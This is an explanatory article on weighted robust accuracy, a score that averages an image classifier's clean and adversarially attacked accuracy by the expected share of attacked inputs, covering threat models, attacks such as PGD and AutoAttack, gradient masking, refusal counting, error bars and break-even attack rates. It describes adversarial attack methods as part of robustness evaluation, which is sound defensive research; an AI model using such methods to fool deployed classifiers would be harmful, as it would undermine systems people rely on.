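# Combining clean and attacked accuracy in one score, weighted by how often attacks are expected

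## Clean accuracy, attacked accuracy and their weighted average

Weighted robust accuracy is a single score for a machine learning model that receives inputs from both honest users and attackers. It is a weighted average of the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and its accuracy on inputs that an attacker has tampered with. The weight on the second accuracy is the share of inputs that the operator expects attackers to control. Researchers developed the score for image classifiers, which assign a label such as "stop sign" to a picture, but the arithmetic is the same for a spam filter or an application built on a language model.

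### Inputs designed to cause mistakes

One accuracy is not enough, because a classifier that is nearly always right on ordinary pictures can fail on most of them after a change too small for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave what became the standard illustration. They took GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into the categories of the ImageNet collection, and a photograph that it classified correctly. For each pixel they computed the direction in which a small change would increase the network's error, and then they moved every pixel by the same tiny amount in that direction:

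x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the loss that training minimises. ε is 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look identical, but the network's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the caption in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

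Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect by the number of pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack shifts the output by εmn, which grows with n even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With a larger ε that still left the images easy for a person to read, the same one-step method raised the error rate of a simple handwritten-digit classifier to 99.9%.

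Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, but have defined the term in different ways. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture on security, prefers to define them broadly, as any inputs that an attacker has designed to make the model err. The attacker can change an input by any amount, or find an unaltered one, such as an odd photograph, that confuses the model. An input still counts even if the model handles it correctly. If the definition required the model to err, accuracy on adversarial examples would always be zero. A benign input is one that nobody has altered or chosen in order to make the model fail.

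Accuracy under attack means little until the evaluator states which attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask evaluators to give a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may want to cause any error or a particular one, such as making a detector pass a malicious program as harmless. The attacker's knowledge ranges from full access to the model's parameters ("white box") to none ("black box"). For images, the threat model usually limits how much the attacker can change each pixel. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, a common limit is 8/255 of the full brightness range. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because they make robustness well defined and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail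 under more realistic conditions too.

### What robustness costs

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches the permitted changes δ to each training image x for the one that raises the loss L the most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on those worst cases. On CIFAR-10, this training raised the attacked accuracy of their larger network from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

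The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk since then but has not gone away. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still counts adversarial training among the most effective defences and treats the lost accuracy as a problem to solve. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinarily trained ones, nearly all with the same or a similar architecture. The mean loss in clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points, on CIFAR-10 with a comparatively weak attack, to 17.5 points on the hundred-class CIFAR-100. The robust model had higher clean accuracy than its counterpart in only two cases, each time by about 0.4 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison gets 93.6% of unaltered images right and 75.28% of attacked ones.

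*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gave an early explanation, using an artificial task in which the label is +1 or −1. One feature of the input agrees with the label 95% of the time and is too large for a small perturbation to reverse. Many other features are noisy and each lean very slightly towards the label. A classifier that averages these weak features is right more than 99% of the time, because averaging cancels most of the noise. But an attacker who can shift every feature by twice the size of the lean can reverse the lean in all of them, which reduces accuracy to below 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

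Tsipras and colleagues also proved that every classifier faces this trade-off in their artificial task. A classifier that gets a share δ of clean inputs wrong can get at most 19δ of the attacked ones right, so 99% clean accuracy limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. It is less certain how closely real photographs resemble this task. Adversarial training can even improve clean accuracy when training data are scarce. Where it lowers clean accuracy, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the loss to how the method handles images close to the border between two classes, which better training might fix.

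Bunzel reports the two accuracies side by side and does not combine them into one number, arguing that the trade-off is inherently two-dimensional. This is a sound way to describe the models, but anyone choosing one to deploy must still decide how much clean accuracy to give up for how much robustness. The weighted average makes that decision explicit.

### The formula

The score combines three quantities. Clean accuracy, c, is the share of benign test inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy, r, is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right when the evaluator applies a stated attack to them. The attack rate, π, is the share of inputs in actual use that attackers control. Nobody knows π in advance, so the formula uses a belief about it, which statisticians call a prior.

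The derivation uses a device from Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*. Every input carries a hidden variable z, which is 1 if the input is adversarial and 0 if it is benign. The probability that z = 1 is π. By the law of total probability, the chance that the model is right on the next input is its chance in each state multiplied by the probability of that state:

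P(correct) = P(z = 0) · P(correct | z = 0) + P(z = 1) · P(correct | z = 1)

Substituting the three quantities gives

S = (1 − π)c + πr

Gürel and colleagues named this "Weighted Robust Accuracy". The trade-off exists only because the operator cannot see z. If z were visible, the operator could send benign inputs to the model with the best c and attacked inputs to the model with the best r.

Suppose a model has c = 90% and r = 50%, and its operator expects attackers to control a fifth of the inputs, so π = 0.2. Then S = 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. Out of 1,000 inputs, the model gets 720 of the 800 benign ones and 100 of the 200 attacked ones right. The attacked inputs account for 100 of its 180 errors.

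As π rises from 0 to 1, S moves along a straight line from c to r. For this model, each percentage point added to π lowers S by 0.4 of a point. At π = 0.2, benign inputs are four times as common as attacked ones, so one point of clean accuracy raises S as much as four points of robust accuracy. A model with c = 95% and r = 30% therefore also scores 82%, although it is much less accurate under attack.

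The derivation is exact only if c and r are the accuracies on the inputs that actually arrive in each state. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) had already modelled data as a mixture governed by a true-or-false variable for "manipulated", whose probability could differ between classes. In its spam-filter example, the attacker disguises every spam message and never touches legitimate mail. The attack rate is then the share of spam, c is the accuracy on legitimate mail and r is the accuracy on disguised spam. Image benchmarks usually compute r by attacking the same test pictures that gave c, which assumes that attackers start from the same mix of pictures as everyone else.

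### How the score came about

Weighted averages of clean and attacked performance go back at least to 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on a loss that weighted clean and attacked inputs equally. Equal weighting was their first guess, and they kept it because it worked well enough. They did not present it as an estimate of how often attacks happen.

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) based the weight on the probability that an attacker is present. They proposed a defence that trains a network to produce similar outputs for an image and its attacked version. They compared it with two other models by plotting the accuracy of all three against this probability, so that readers could look up the best model for their own estimate of it.

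Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reprinted the plot with an argument they attribute to their co-author Goodfellow. Tuning a model for clean accuracy alone in effect assumes that no attacker will ever appear, which is usually too optimistic, while tuning for attacked accuracy alone assumes that every input is an attack, which is usually too pessimistic. The test should instead approximate the conditions of deployment. In his lecture, Goodfellow turned this into a rule that one should choose the model that does best on a test set containing the expected proportion of adversarial examples.

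His co-authors were warier of giving up clean accuracy. Many of the defence papers they reviewed proposed methods that make more mistakes on unaltered images, and an attacker can exploit those mistakes by submitting ordinary inputs until one fails. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and they conclude that worse clean accuracy should count as worse security by default. Goodfellow answered that security also depends on how easily attackers can find an error and repeat it. Part of the disagreement is about which threat model to choose, and the score can accommodate that part because the same lines could be drawn for the test set attack, according to the caption to the reprinted plot. Carlini and colleagues reach a position similar to Goodfellow's by considering the operator's interests. They write that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are very unlikely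 and the errors they cause do little harm.

Two groups of researchers gave the formula different names in 2021. In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) objected that papers on attacks and defences assume the proportion of adversarial examples is either 0% or 100%. They defined the "correct classification rate", which is S with ρ in place of π, as part of a game between an attacker and a defender. Gürel and colleagues used the formula, under their own name for it, as the performance measure in a proof about adding logical rules to a classifier.

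### Three assumptions behind the literal reading

S can be read as the share of inputs that the model will get right in use only if the tested attacks resemble the real ones, all errors are equally serious, and the attack rate does not depend on which model the operator deploys. Goodfellow raised all three points when he discussed the 2018 plot.

The resemblance between tested and real attacks is the easiest to get wrong. A measured r is normally an upper bound, since a stronger attack within the same threat model could lower it. Kannan and colleagues reported that their defence had 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against white-box attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label. Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced that figure to 0.6% under the threat model the defence was meant for. Because S multiplies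 r by π, this correction would lower the score by about 5.5 points at an attack rate of 0.2. Real attackers may also use methods that the test didn't cover. Gilmer and colleagues observe that somebody who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which accuracy against tiny pixel changes doesn't account for.

Samsinger and colleagues formally assume, as a simplification, that a mistake on a benign input does as much harm as a mistake on an attacked one. This does not hold in spam filtering, where losing an important email does more harm than letting an advertisement through. When the harms differ, S still gives the expected share of correct answers, but the model with the higher S may do more harm overall.

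The attack rate may also depend on the choice of model, because attackers have reason to concentrate on systems they can beat. If the model with c = 90% and r = 50% attracted enough attackers to raise π from 0.2 to 0.3, its score would fall from 82% to 78% with no change in either accuracy. Comparing it with a more robust model using π = 0.2 for both would then overstate its score by four percentage points.

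## Measuring the two accuracies

To measure clean accuracy, an evaluator runs the model on labelled test inputs it was not trained on and counts the correct answers. Robust accuracy takes more work to measure because the result depends on which attacks the evaluator tries and how well they suit the model. The evaluator has to define the threat model, choose the test inputs, run the attacks, decide how to count refusals, and compute error bars, in that order.

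### Fixing the threat model

The threat model used to measure r should describe the same attackers whose share of the inputs is π. If π is the share of inputs from people who hold printed photographs up to a face-recognition camera, r should not be measured with invisible pixel changes.

Carlini and colleagues also adopt Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The operator may still keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. New random numbers that the model draws for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

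### Choosing the test inputs

When the evaluator measures c and r on the same inputs, r cannot exceed c. An input that the model gets wrong before the attack also counts as wrong under attack, since the attacker could leave it unchanged. Some researchers instead divide the number of inputs that the model still gets right under attack by the number it got right before. By this measure, a model with c = 90% and r = 50% has a "robustness" of 55.6%, and multiplying that figure by c gives r.

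Real attackers do not pick their starting points at random. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, estimated how much this could matter. For each attacked image they computed a margin, which is the model's confidence in the correct label minus its highest confidence in any wrong one. They then supposed that attackers favour images with low margins:

r_α = Σᵢ pᵢ · 1[model is right on attacked image i], with pᵢ proportional to exp(−α · marginᵢ)

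At α = 0 attackers choose uniformly, which gives the ordinary r. At α = 2 they choose an image with a margin of −0.5 about 7.4 times as often as one with a margin of +0.5. The accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on the same altered images fell from 53.38% under uniform choice to 33.36% at α = 1 and 19.78% at α = 2. These α values are assumptions and do not come from observing attackers. As α grows, the accuracy of any model that fails on even one attacked image tends to zero. The result therefore shows how sensitive r is to the attacker's freedom of choice, but the right figure for a given system remains unknown.

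In the test set attack, the attacker submits one unaltered input drawn at random, which fools the model with probability 1 − c. Under this threat model r equals c, so S equals c at every attack rate and the model with the higher clean accuracy always scores higher. An attacker who can search for a failing input in private, or try repeatedly in one session, succeeds with a probability much higher than 1 − c. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from users who had fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that detects hot dogs, with objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone. Fooling the app this way does not seem to have required any knowledge of machine learning.

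Many attackers don't start from a given picture. Spammers compose their images from scratch, and people who illegally stream a boxing match crop it or film it off a television screen, since their viewers don't mind. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes to a picture they had not chosen, and found none. They also tried cruder changes on a handwritten-digit classifier that had withstood many attacks limited to small pixel changes. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only the background pixels but set no limit on the size of the change. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle caused an error after a median of six tries.

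An evaluator who has a record of real attacks can add them to the test set and compute r on them, which is better than altering benchmark pictures. The weakness is that the attackers were targeting an earlier model.

### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which no permitted change makes the model err. A successful attack proves that an input is vulnerable, but an attack may fail only because it was poor. On a given set of test inputs, the measured figure can therefore be too high but never too low. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) note in *RobustBench* that computing the exact figure is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

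Certified methods give a lower bound on accuracy under attack by proving that no change within some limit can alter the model's answer. This bound is often far below the true accuracy. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), one leading family of these methods can typically certify only limits smaller than changes people cannot see. Most evaluators rely on attacks for this reason.

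Attacks often fail for technical reasons unrelated to robustness. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the model's loss, pulls the image back inside the permitted limit, and repeats. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how a confident network can cause PGD to fail by accident. When the network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. When they divided the output scores of one such CIFAR-10 defence by a constant, which doesn't change the network's decisions, PGD found many errors that it had missed. Researchers call such effects gradient masking.

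Carlini and colleagues recommend checks that expose a failing attack:

- Doubling the number of steps should not find more errors. If it does, the attack had not finished.
- A larger permitted change should never lower the attack's success rate, and an unlimited change should raise it to 100%. An attacker who may move every pixel by half the brightness range can turn any picture plain grey.
- Attacks that use the model's gradients should succeed more often than attacks that do not, since they have more information.

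### AutoAttack and attacks adapted to the defence

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to tune attacks by hand. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They begin with steps of twice the permitted change, and at fixed checkpoints they halve the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled. After each halving they resume from the best image so far. One version uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a loss that rescaling the scores cannot affect:

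DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the trick of extreme confidence no longer works. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

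Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. All but two of the models had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their original papers had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

The full suite takes a lot of compute, so evaluators sometimes cut it down. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results from a quarter of the test images, with 40 steps instead of 100 and without FAB. Using fewer images makes r noisier, and using fewer steps can only make it too high. Values of r from reduced and full suites are therefore not comparable, and comparing scores based on them favours the model that was tested less strictly.

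Croce and Hein present even the full suite as a minimum. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that every proposed defence also needs an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defences whose authors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen, and they conclude that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

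Some defences give the model a "dummy" class alongside each real one, so that a ten-class model has twenty outputs. Training steers attacked pictures of a cat towards "dummy cat", which the model then reports as "cat". AutoAttack pushes the picture away from "cat" and stops when another output scores highest, but that output is usually "dummy cat", so the answer is still correct. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack adapted to these defences, which lowers the real and dummy scores together. It reduced the robust accuracy of a leading defence of this kind on CIFAR-10 from 58.61% to 29.52%. At π = 0.5, this lowers S by 14.5 points, far more than the differences that usually separate competing models.

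### How RobustBench standardises the test

RobustBench is a public leaderboard and library of robust image classifiers. Its organisers fix the datasets and the maximum change to each pixel, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They run AutoAttack on the submitted models themselves, and the library computes c and r with a single command. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard also shows the lower accuracy.

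Croce and colleagues exclude models that have zero gradients, make random choices when classifying, or solve an optimisation problem for each input. Standard attacks fail on these models even when they are not robust. Excluding them keeps the comparison fair but leaves some defences out. Scoring an excluded model requires a purpose-built attack.

AutoAttack also prints a warning about possible gradient masking when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. One model prompted this rule. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues reduced it to 7.40% just by restarting Square Attack 30 times. With π = 0.2, S would be nine points too high using the reported figure and more than two points too high using AutoAttack's.

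### Several attacks: the worst case or a mixture

With more than one attack, r can mean two things. Worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs that the model gets right under every attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend it, and AutoAttack computes it automatically. In a mixture, each attack a instead has its own share πₐ of all inputs, and these shares add up to π:

S = (1 − π)c + Σₐ πₐrₐ

Suppose attackers control a fifth of the inputs, and that 30% of them alter pixels while 70% rotate the picture. The pixel attack's share is then 0.06 and the rotation's is 0.14. Two invented models compare as follows:

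| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on benign inputs | 90% | 90% |
| Right under the pixel attack | 60% | 58% |
| Right under the rotation | 70% | 58% |
| Right under both attacks | 45% | 55% |
| S with worst-case accuracy | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| S with the mixture | 85.4% | 83.6% |

Model A is more accurate than Model B against each attack separately, but the two attacks tend to cause errors on different pictures. Model B misclassifies mostly the same pictures under both. Model A therefore scores higher on the mixture of attacks, while Model B scores higher on the worst case, where a picture counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both attacks.

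The right calculation depends on the attackers. Worst-case accuracy is appropriate when an attacker can try both methods on an input and submit whichever works. If each attacker knows only one method and uses it on whatever input they have, the mixture is appropriate. Worst-case accuracy never exceeds the accuracy under any mixture of the same attacks, so it is the cautious choice when the share of attackers using each method is unknown.

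A plain average over whichever attacks the evaluator happened to run fits neither case. Croce and colleagues list this kind of averaging among the shortcomings of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC. Adding a weak attack would raise the average without making the model safer.

### Random perturbations

Instead of attacking the model, some researchers add random noise to an input many times and record how often the model is still correct, which they call probabilistic robustness. The results are very different from those of an attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials, whereas an attacker searches for that failure.

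*Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRBench, which compares 13 training methods across 222 models and seven datasets. It tests each model under random noise and under four attacks, including AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network had 94.85% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. It stayed right on 97.64% of noisy inputs when the noise could move each pixel by up to 0.03 of the brightness range, close to the usual 8/255. A network with standard adversarial training had 83.83% clean accuracy and 46.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, and it stayed right on 99.63% of noisy inputs.

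The noise figures cover only images that the model classified correctly before noise was added, while the attack figures cover all images. Multiplying the noise figures by clean accuracy makes the two comparable, assuming that noise never corrects a mistake. The ordinary network then classifies about 92.6% of noisy images correctly, and the adversarially trained network about 83.5%. If noise replaces attacks in the score, the ordinary network has the higher S at every value of π, whereas with AutoAttack the adversarially trained network has the higher S once attacks are common enough.

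Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually makes a network robust to noise as well, while training on noise gives almost no protection against strong attacks. The size of the noise also matters. When they quadrupled the noise limit to 0.12, the ordinary network stayed correct on only 47.07% of noisy inputs, compared with 94.85% for the adversarially trained one.

These tests use noise from a known distribution, such as uniform or Gaussian, but an evaluator rarely knows what noise to expect. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for the distribution that lowers the model's accuracy most. Its method trains a small network to output a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which can vary with the image and its label, and draws random perturbations from that mixture. Of the CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet18 classifier had classified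 correctly, it still classified 97.21% correctly under uniform noise, 76.29% under the learned noise and 0% under AutoAttack, all with a limit of 16/255. With its clean accuracy of 87.72% and π = 0.2, S is about 87.2% if the evaluator treats uniform noise as the attack, 83.6% for the learned noise and 70.2% for AutoAttack.

They also prove that accuracy under the worst noise distribution always lies between worst-case accuracy and accuracy under any fixed distribution from the same set. If the set includes distributions that put all their weight on one perturbation for each input, the worst noise is the best attack. Like measured robust accuracy, their estimates can be too high, because the search may miss the worst distribution. Noise that depended only on the label reduced accuracy to 64.88%, while noise that could depend on both the image and the label reduced it only to 76.27%. The second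 search had more freedom and should have reduced accuracy at least as much, so 76.27% cannot be the true minimum.

Random noise is a reasonable model of unsophisticated attackers who alter inputs blindly. But pictures with noise from a camera sensor are benign inputs, because nobody added the noise to cause an error, and they belong in the test set for c.

### Counting refusals

Some systems decline to answer when an input looks suspicious. The evaluator must then decide whether to count a refusal as correct or incorrect, and this choice can change S more than a better defence would. Suppose a model receives 1,000 benign inputs, answers 860 correctly and 60 incorrectly, and refuses 80. When an attacker alters the same inputs, the model answers 400 correctly and 250 incorrectly, and refuses 350.

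| How refusals count | c | r | S at π = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on all inputs | 86.0% | 40.0% | 76.8% |
| Wrong on benign inputs, right on attacked ones | 86.0% | 75.0% | 83.8% |
| Left out of both counts | 93.5% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Right on all inputs | 94.0% | 75.0% | 90.2% |

Counting every refusal as right gives a perfect score to a system that refuses everything. Leaving refusals out lets a system raise its score by answering only easy inputs. Counting refusals as right only under attack is usually sensible for a filter whose job is to stop attacks, and a system that refuses everything then scores only π. But if the attacker wants to make the system unusable, a refusal is a success for the attacker and should count as wrong. Carlini and colleagues observe that some applications must classify merely noisy inputs, even if they can refuse adversarial ones.

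Most such systems have an adjustable threshold for rejecting suspicious inputs. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to plot how clean accuracy falls as the system rejects more inputs. Each threshold gives its own c and r, so the evaluator can compute S for each threshold as if it were a separate model. The attacks must target the whole system, including the detector that decides which inputs to reject. If they are designed to fool only the classifier, they don't test the detector, and the measured r is too high.

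### Error bars

A test set is a sample, and another sample would have given slightly different accuracies. For each test input i, let Aᵢ be 1 if the model is right on the unaltered input and 0 otherwise, and let Rᵢ be the same for the attacked input. The measured score is the average over n inputs of

Yᵢ = (1 − π)Aᵢ + πRᵢ

The variance of Aᵢ is c(1 − c) and that of Rᵢ is r(1 − r). The two are not independent, because they concern the same input. If every attacked success is also a clean success, AᵢRᵢ always equals Rᵢ, so its mean is r and the covariance is r − cr = r(1 − c). The variance of the measured score is therefore

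Var(S) = [(1 − π)²c(1 − c) + π²r(1 − r) + 2π(1 − π)r(1 − c)] / n

For c = 88.2%, r = 47.44%, π = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the three terms in the bracket are 0.0260, 0.0623 and 0.0280. They add up to 0.1163, which gives a standard error of about 0.34 percentage points and a 95% interval of about ±0.67 points. Leaving out the covariance would understate the standard error as 0.30 points.

Attacking fewer images widens the interval. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports AutoAttack results on 1,024 images. With that many images, the standard error in this example would be 1.07 points. Measuring clean accuracy takes almost no compute, so an evaluator can compute c on all n images and r on a random subset of m. The middle term is then divided by m and the other two by n. With n = 10,000 and m = 1,024, the standard error falls to 0.81 points.

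The formula fails when refusals count as right only under attack, because a model that answers an unaltered input wrongly can then be scored right for refusing the attacked version. The evaluator can instead compute Yᵢ for every input and divide the standard deviation of Yᵢ by √n, which works under any convention. The same method is best for comparing two models on the same images, with Yᵢ replaced by the difference between the two models' Yᵢ on each image. The resulting standard error of the average difference is usually smaller than the 0.48 points one would get by treating two standard errors of 0.34 as independent, because models tend to fail on the same hard images.

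None of these intervals accounts for the possibility that the attack is weak. More test images make the estimate of accuracy under the chosen attack more precise, but they do not bring that accuracy closer to the worst case.

Training also adds variation, because the same method produces a slightly different model each time. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10 for a fast form of adversarial training, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points over four runs. All four runs use the same 10,000 test images, which add a separate sampling error of about 0.50 points. At π = 0.5, the variation between runs would add 0.10 points of variation to S if clean accuracy stayed constant. An operator choosing between two finished models can ignore this variation, but a researcher who claims that one training method beats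 another should compute S for each run and report the spread.

The researcher should also report the runs that failed. Without the safeguard the paper proposes, about half of the runs of the same fast training suffer catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to strong attacks. An average over only the successful runs describes the models an operator would keep, but it greatly overstates the expected result of a single run.

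## Finding the attack rate at which the better model changes

An operator choosing between two models may not need to know the attack rate π exactly. As π rises, the model with the higher score changes at most once. If it changes, the operator only has to judge whether the true rate is above or below the break-even attack rate, π*, where the change happens. π* depends only on the two models' clean and robust accuracies.

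### The break-even formula

Rearranging the formula for weighted robust accuracy gives

S = c − π(c − r)

For a given model, c and r are fixed, so S is a straight line in π, and two different straight lines cross at most once.

Suppose model 1 has the higher clean accuracy and model 2 has the higher robust accuracy. Let Δc = c₁ − c₂ be the clean accuracy that the operator gives up by choosing model 2, and let Δr = r₂ − r₁ be the robust accuracy that the operator gains. Subtracting one score from the other gives

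S₁ − S₂ = (1 − π)Δc − πΔr

The first term is model 1's advantage on benign inputs, and the second is its disadvantage on attacked ones. They cancel when

π* = Δc / (Δc + Δr)

Model 1 scores higher when π is below π*, and model 2 scores higher when π is above it. For example, if model 1 has c = 95% and r = 30% and model 2 has c = 90% and r = 50%, then Δc = 5 and Δr = 20, so their scores are equal at π* = 5/25 = 20%. That is why both scored 82% at π = 0.2 in the first example of the weighted average.

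The formula can also be written in odds, π*/(1 − π*) = Δc/Δr, which is easier to work out mentally. If a defence loses one point of clean accuracy for every nine points of robust accuracy it gains, it breaks even at one attacked input for every nine benign ones.

If one model has both higher clean accuracy and higher attacked accuracy, it scores higher at every attack rate, so there is no break-even rate. The formula then gives a value below 0 or above 1, which means that the better model never changes.

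Samsinger and colleagues obtained the same ratio from their game between attacker and defender, and they state it as a rule: do not defend the classifier if the largest share of inputs that attackers could control is at or below π*. Their full version includes the cost of running each model. Let V be what a right answer is worth to the operator compared with a wrong one, and let k be the extra cost per input of running the robust model. Then

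π* = (Δc + k/V) / (Δc + Δr)

If V is 10 cents and k is 0.1 cents, k/V adds one percentage point to the clean accuracy lost, and the break-even rate in the example rises from 20% to 24%. An adversarially trained network usually has the same architecture as the undefended one, so k is close to zero, but k can be large for defences that classify many randomly altered copies of each input.

### Ten ways to train the same network

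Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, published clean and attacked accuracy for ten versions of one network, which makes their results convenient for finding break-even rates. Their own method, B-MTARD, is a form of distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an already trained "teacher". B-MTARD uses two teachers, an ordinarily trained network for unaltered images and an adversarially trained one for attacked images.

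Two adjustments during training prevent either teacher from dominating. One changes how concentrated each teacher's probabilities are on a single class, until the two teachers' outputs are equally uncertain on average. The other measures how much of the student's initial error relative to each teacher has been removed, and gives more weight to the teacher the student has learned less from.

Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with B-MTARD, with eight other defences and with no defence. They attacked all ten versions, allowing changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The table gives the results under AutoAttack.

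| Training method | c | r | Methods better on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.57% | 0% | none |
| B-MTARD | 88.20% | 47.44% | none |
| MTARD | 87.36% | 46.18% | B-MTARD |
| SCORE | 84.43% | 49.25% | none |
| SAT | 84.20% | 43.49% | B-MTARD, MTARD, SCORE |
| ARD | 84.11% | 48.20% | SCORE |
| RSLAD | 83.99% | 50.98% | none |
| Fair-ARD | 83.41% | 49.21% | SCORE, RSLAD |
| ABSLD | 83.21% | 50.60% | RSLAD |
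| TRADES | 83.00% | 49.03% | SCORE, RSLAD, Fair-ARD, ABSLD |

SAT is the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES and SCORE are variants that aim for a better balance between clean and attacked accuracy. ARD, RSLAD, Fair-ARD and ABSLD distil a single robust teacher, and MTARD is an earlier version of B-MTARD without the adjustment for the teachers' uncertainty.

With more than two models, the evaluator can find every change of winner as follows:

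1. Start at π = 0 with the model that has the highest clean accuracy.
2. Compute its break-even rate against each model that has higher robust accuracy. The model with the lowest break-even rate takes over at that rate.
3. Repeat from the new model until no remaining model has higher robust accuracy.

The procedure starts with the undefended network, whose lowest break-even rate is with B-MTARD, at 6.37/(6.37 + 47.44) = 11.8%. The next lowest is with MTARD, at 13.5%. From B-MTARD, the lowest rate is with RSLAD, at 4.21/(4.21 + 3.54) = 54.3%. No version has higher robust accuracy than RSLAD, so the procedure ends there. The undefended network therefore has the highest combined score if attackers control less than about 11.8% of inputs, B-MTARD has the highest between 11.8% and 54.3%, and RSLAD has the highest above that.

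The result for a second student network, MobileNet-v2, is similar. The undefended version scores highest at attack rates up to 8.7%, B-MTARD from there to 51.0%, and RSLAD above that.

These rates depend on which models are compared. The robust teacher used to train B-MTARD is a larger network with 84.91% clean accuracy and 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, both higher than RSLAD's. An operator who is able to run the teacher should switch from B-MTARD to it at an attack rate of 36.8%, and would never choose RSLAD.

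### Why SCORE never has the highest score

No other version in the table is better than SCORE on both accuracies, but SCORE does not rank first at any attack rate. It scores higher than B-MTARD only when π is above 67.6%, and higher than RSLAD only when π is below 20.3%.

| | S at π = 5% | S at π = 30% | S at π = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89.8% | 66.2% | 28.4% |
| B-MTARD | 86.2% | 76.0% | 59.7% |
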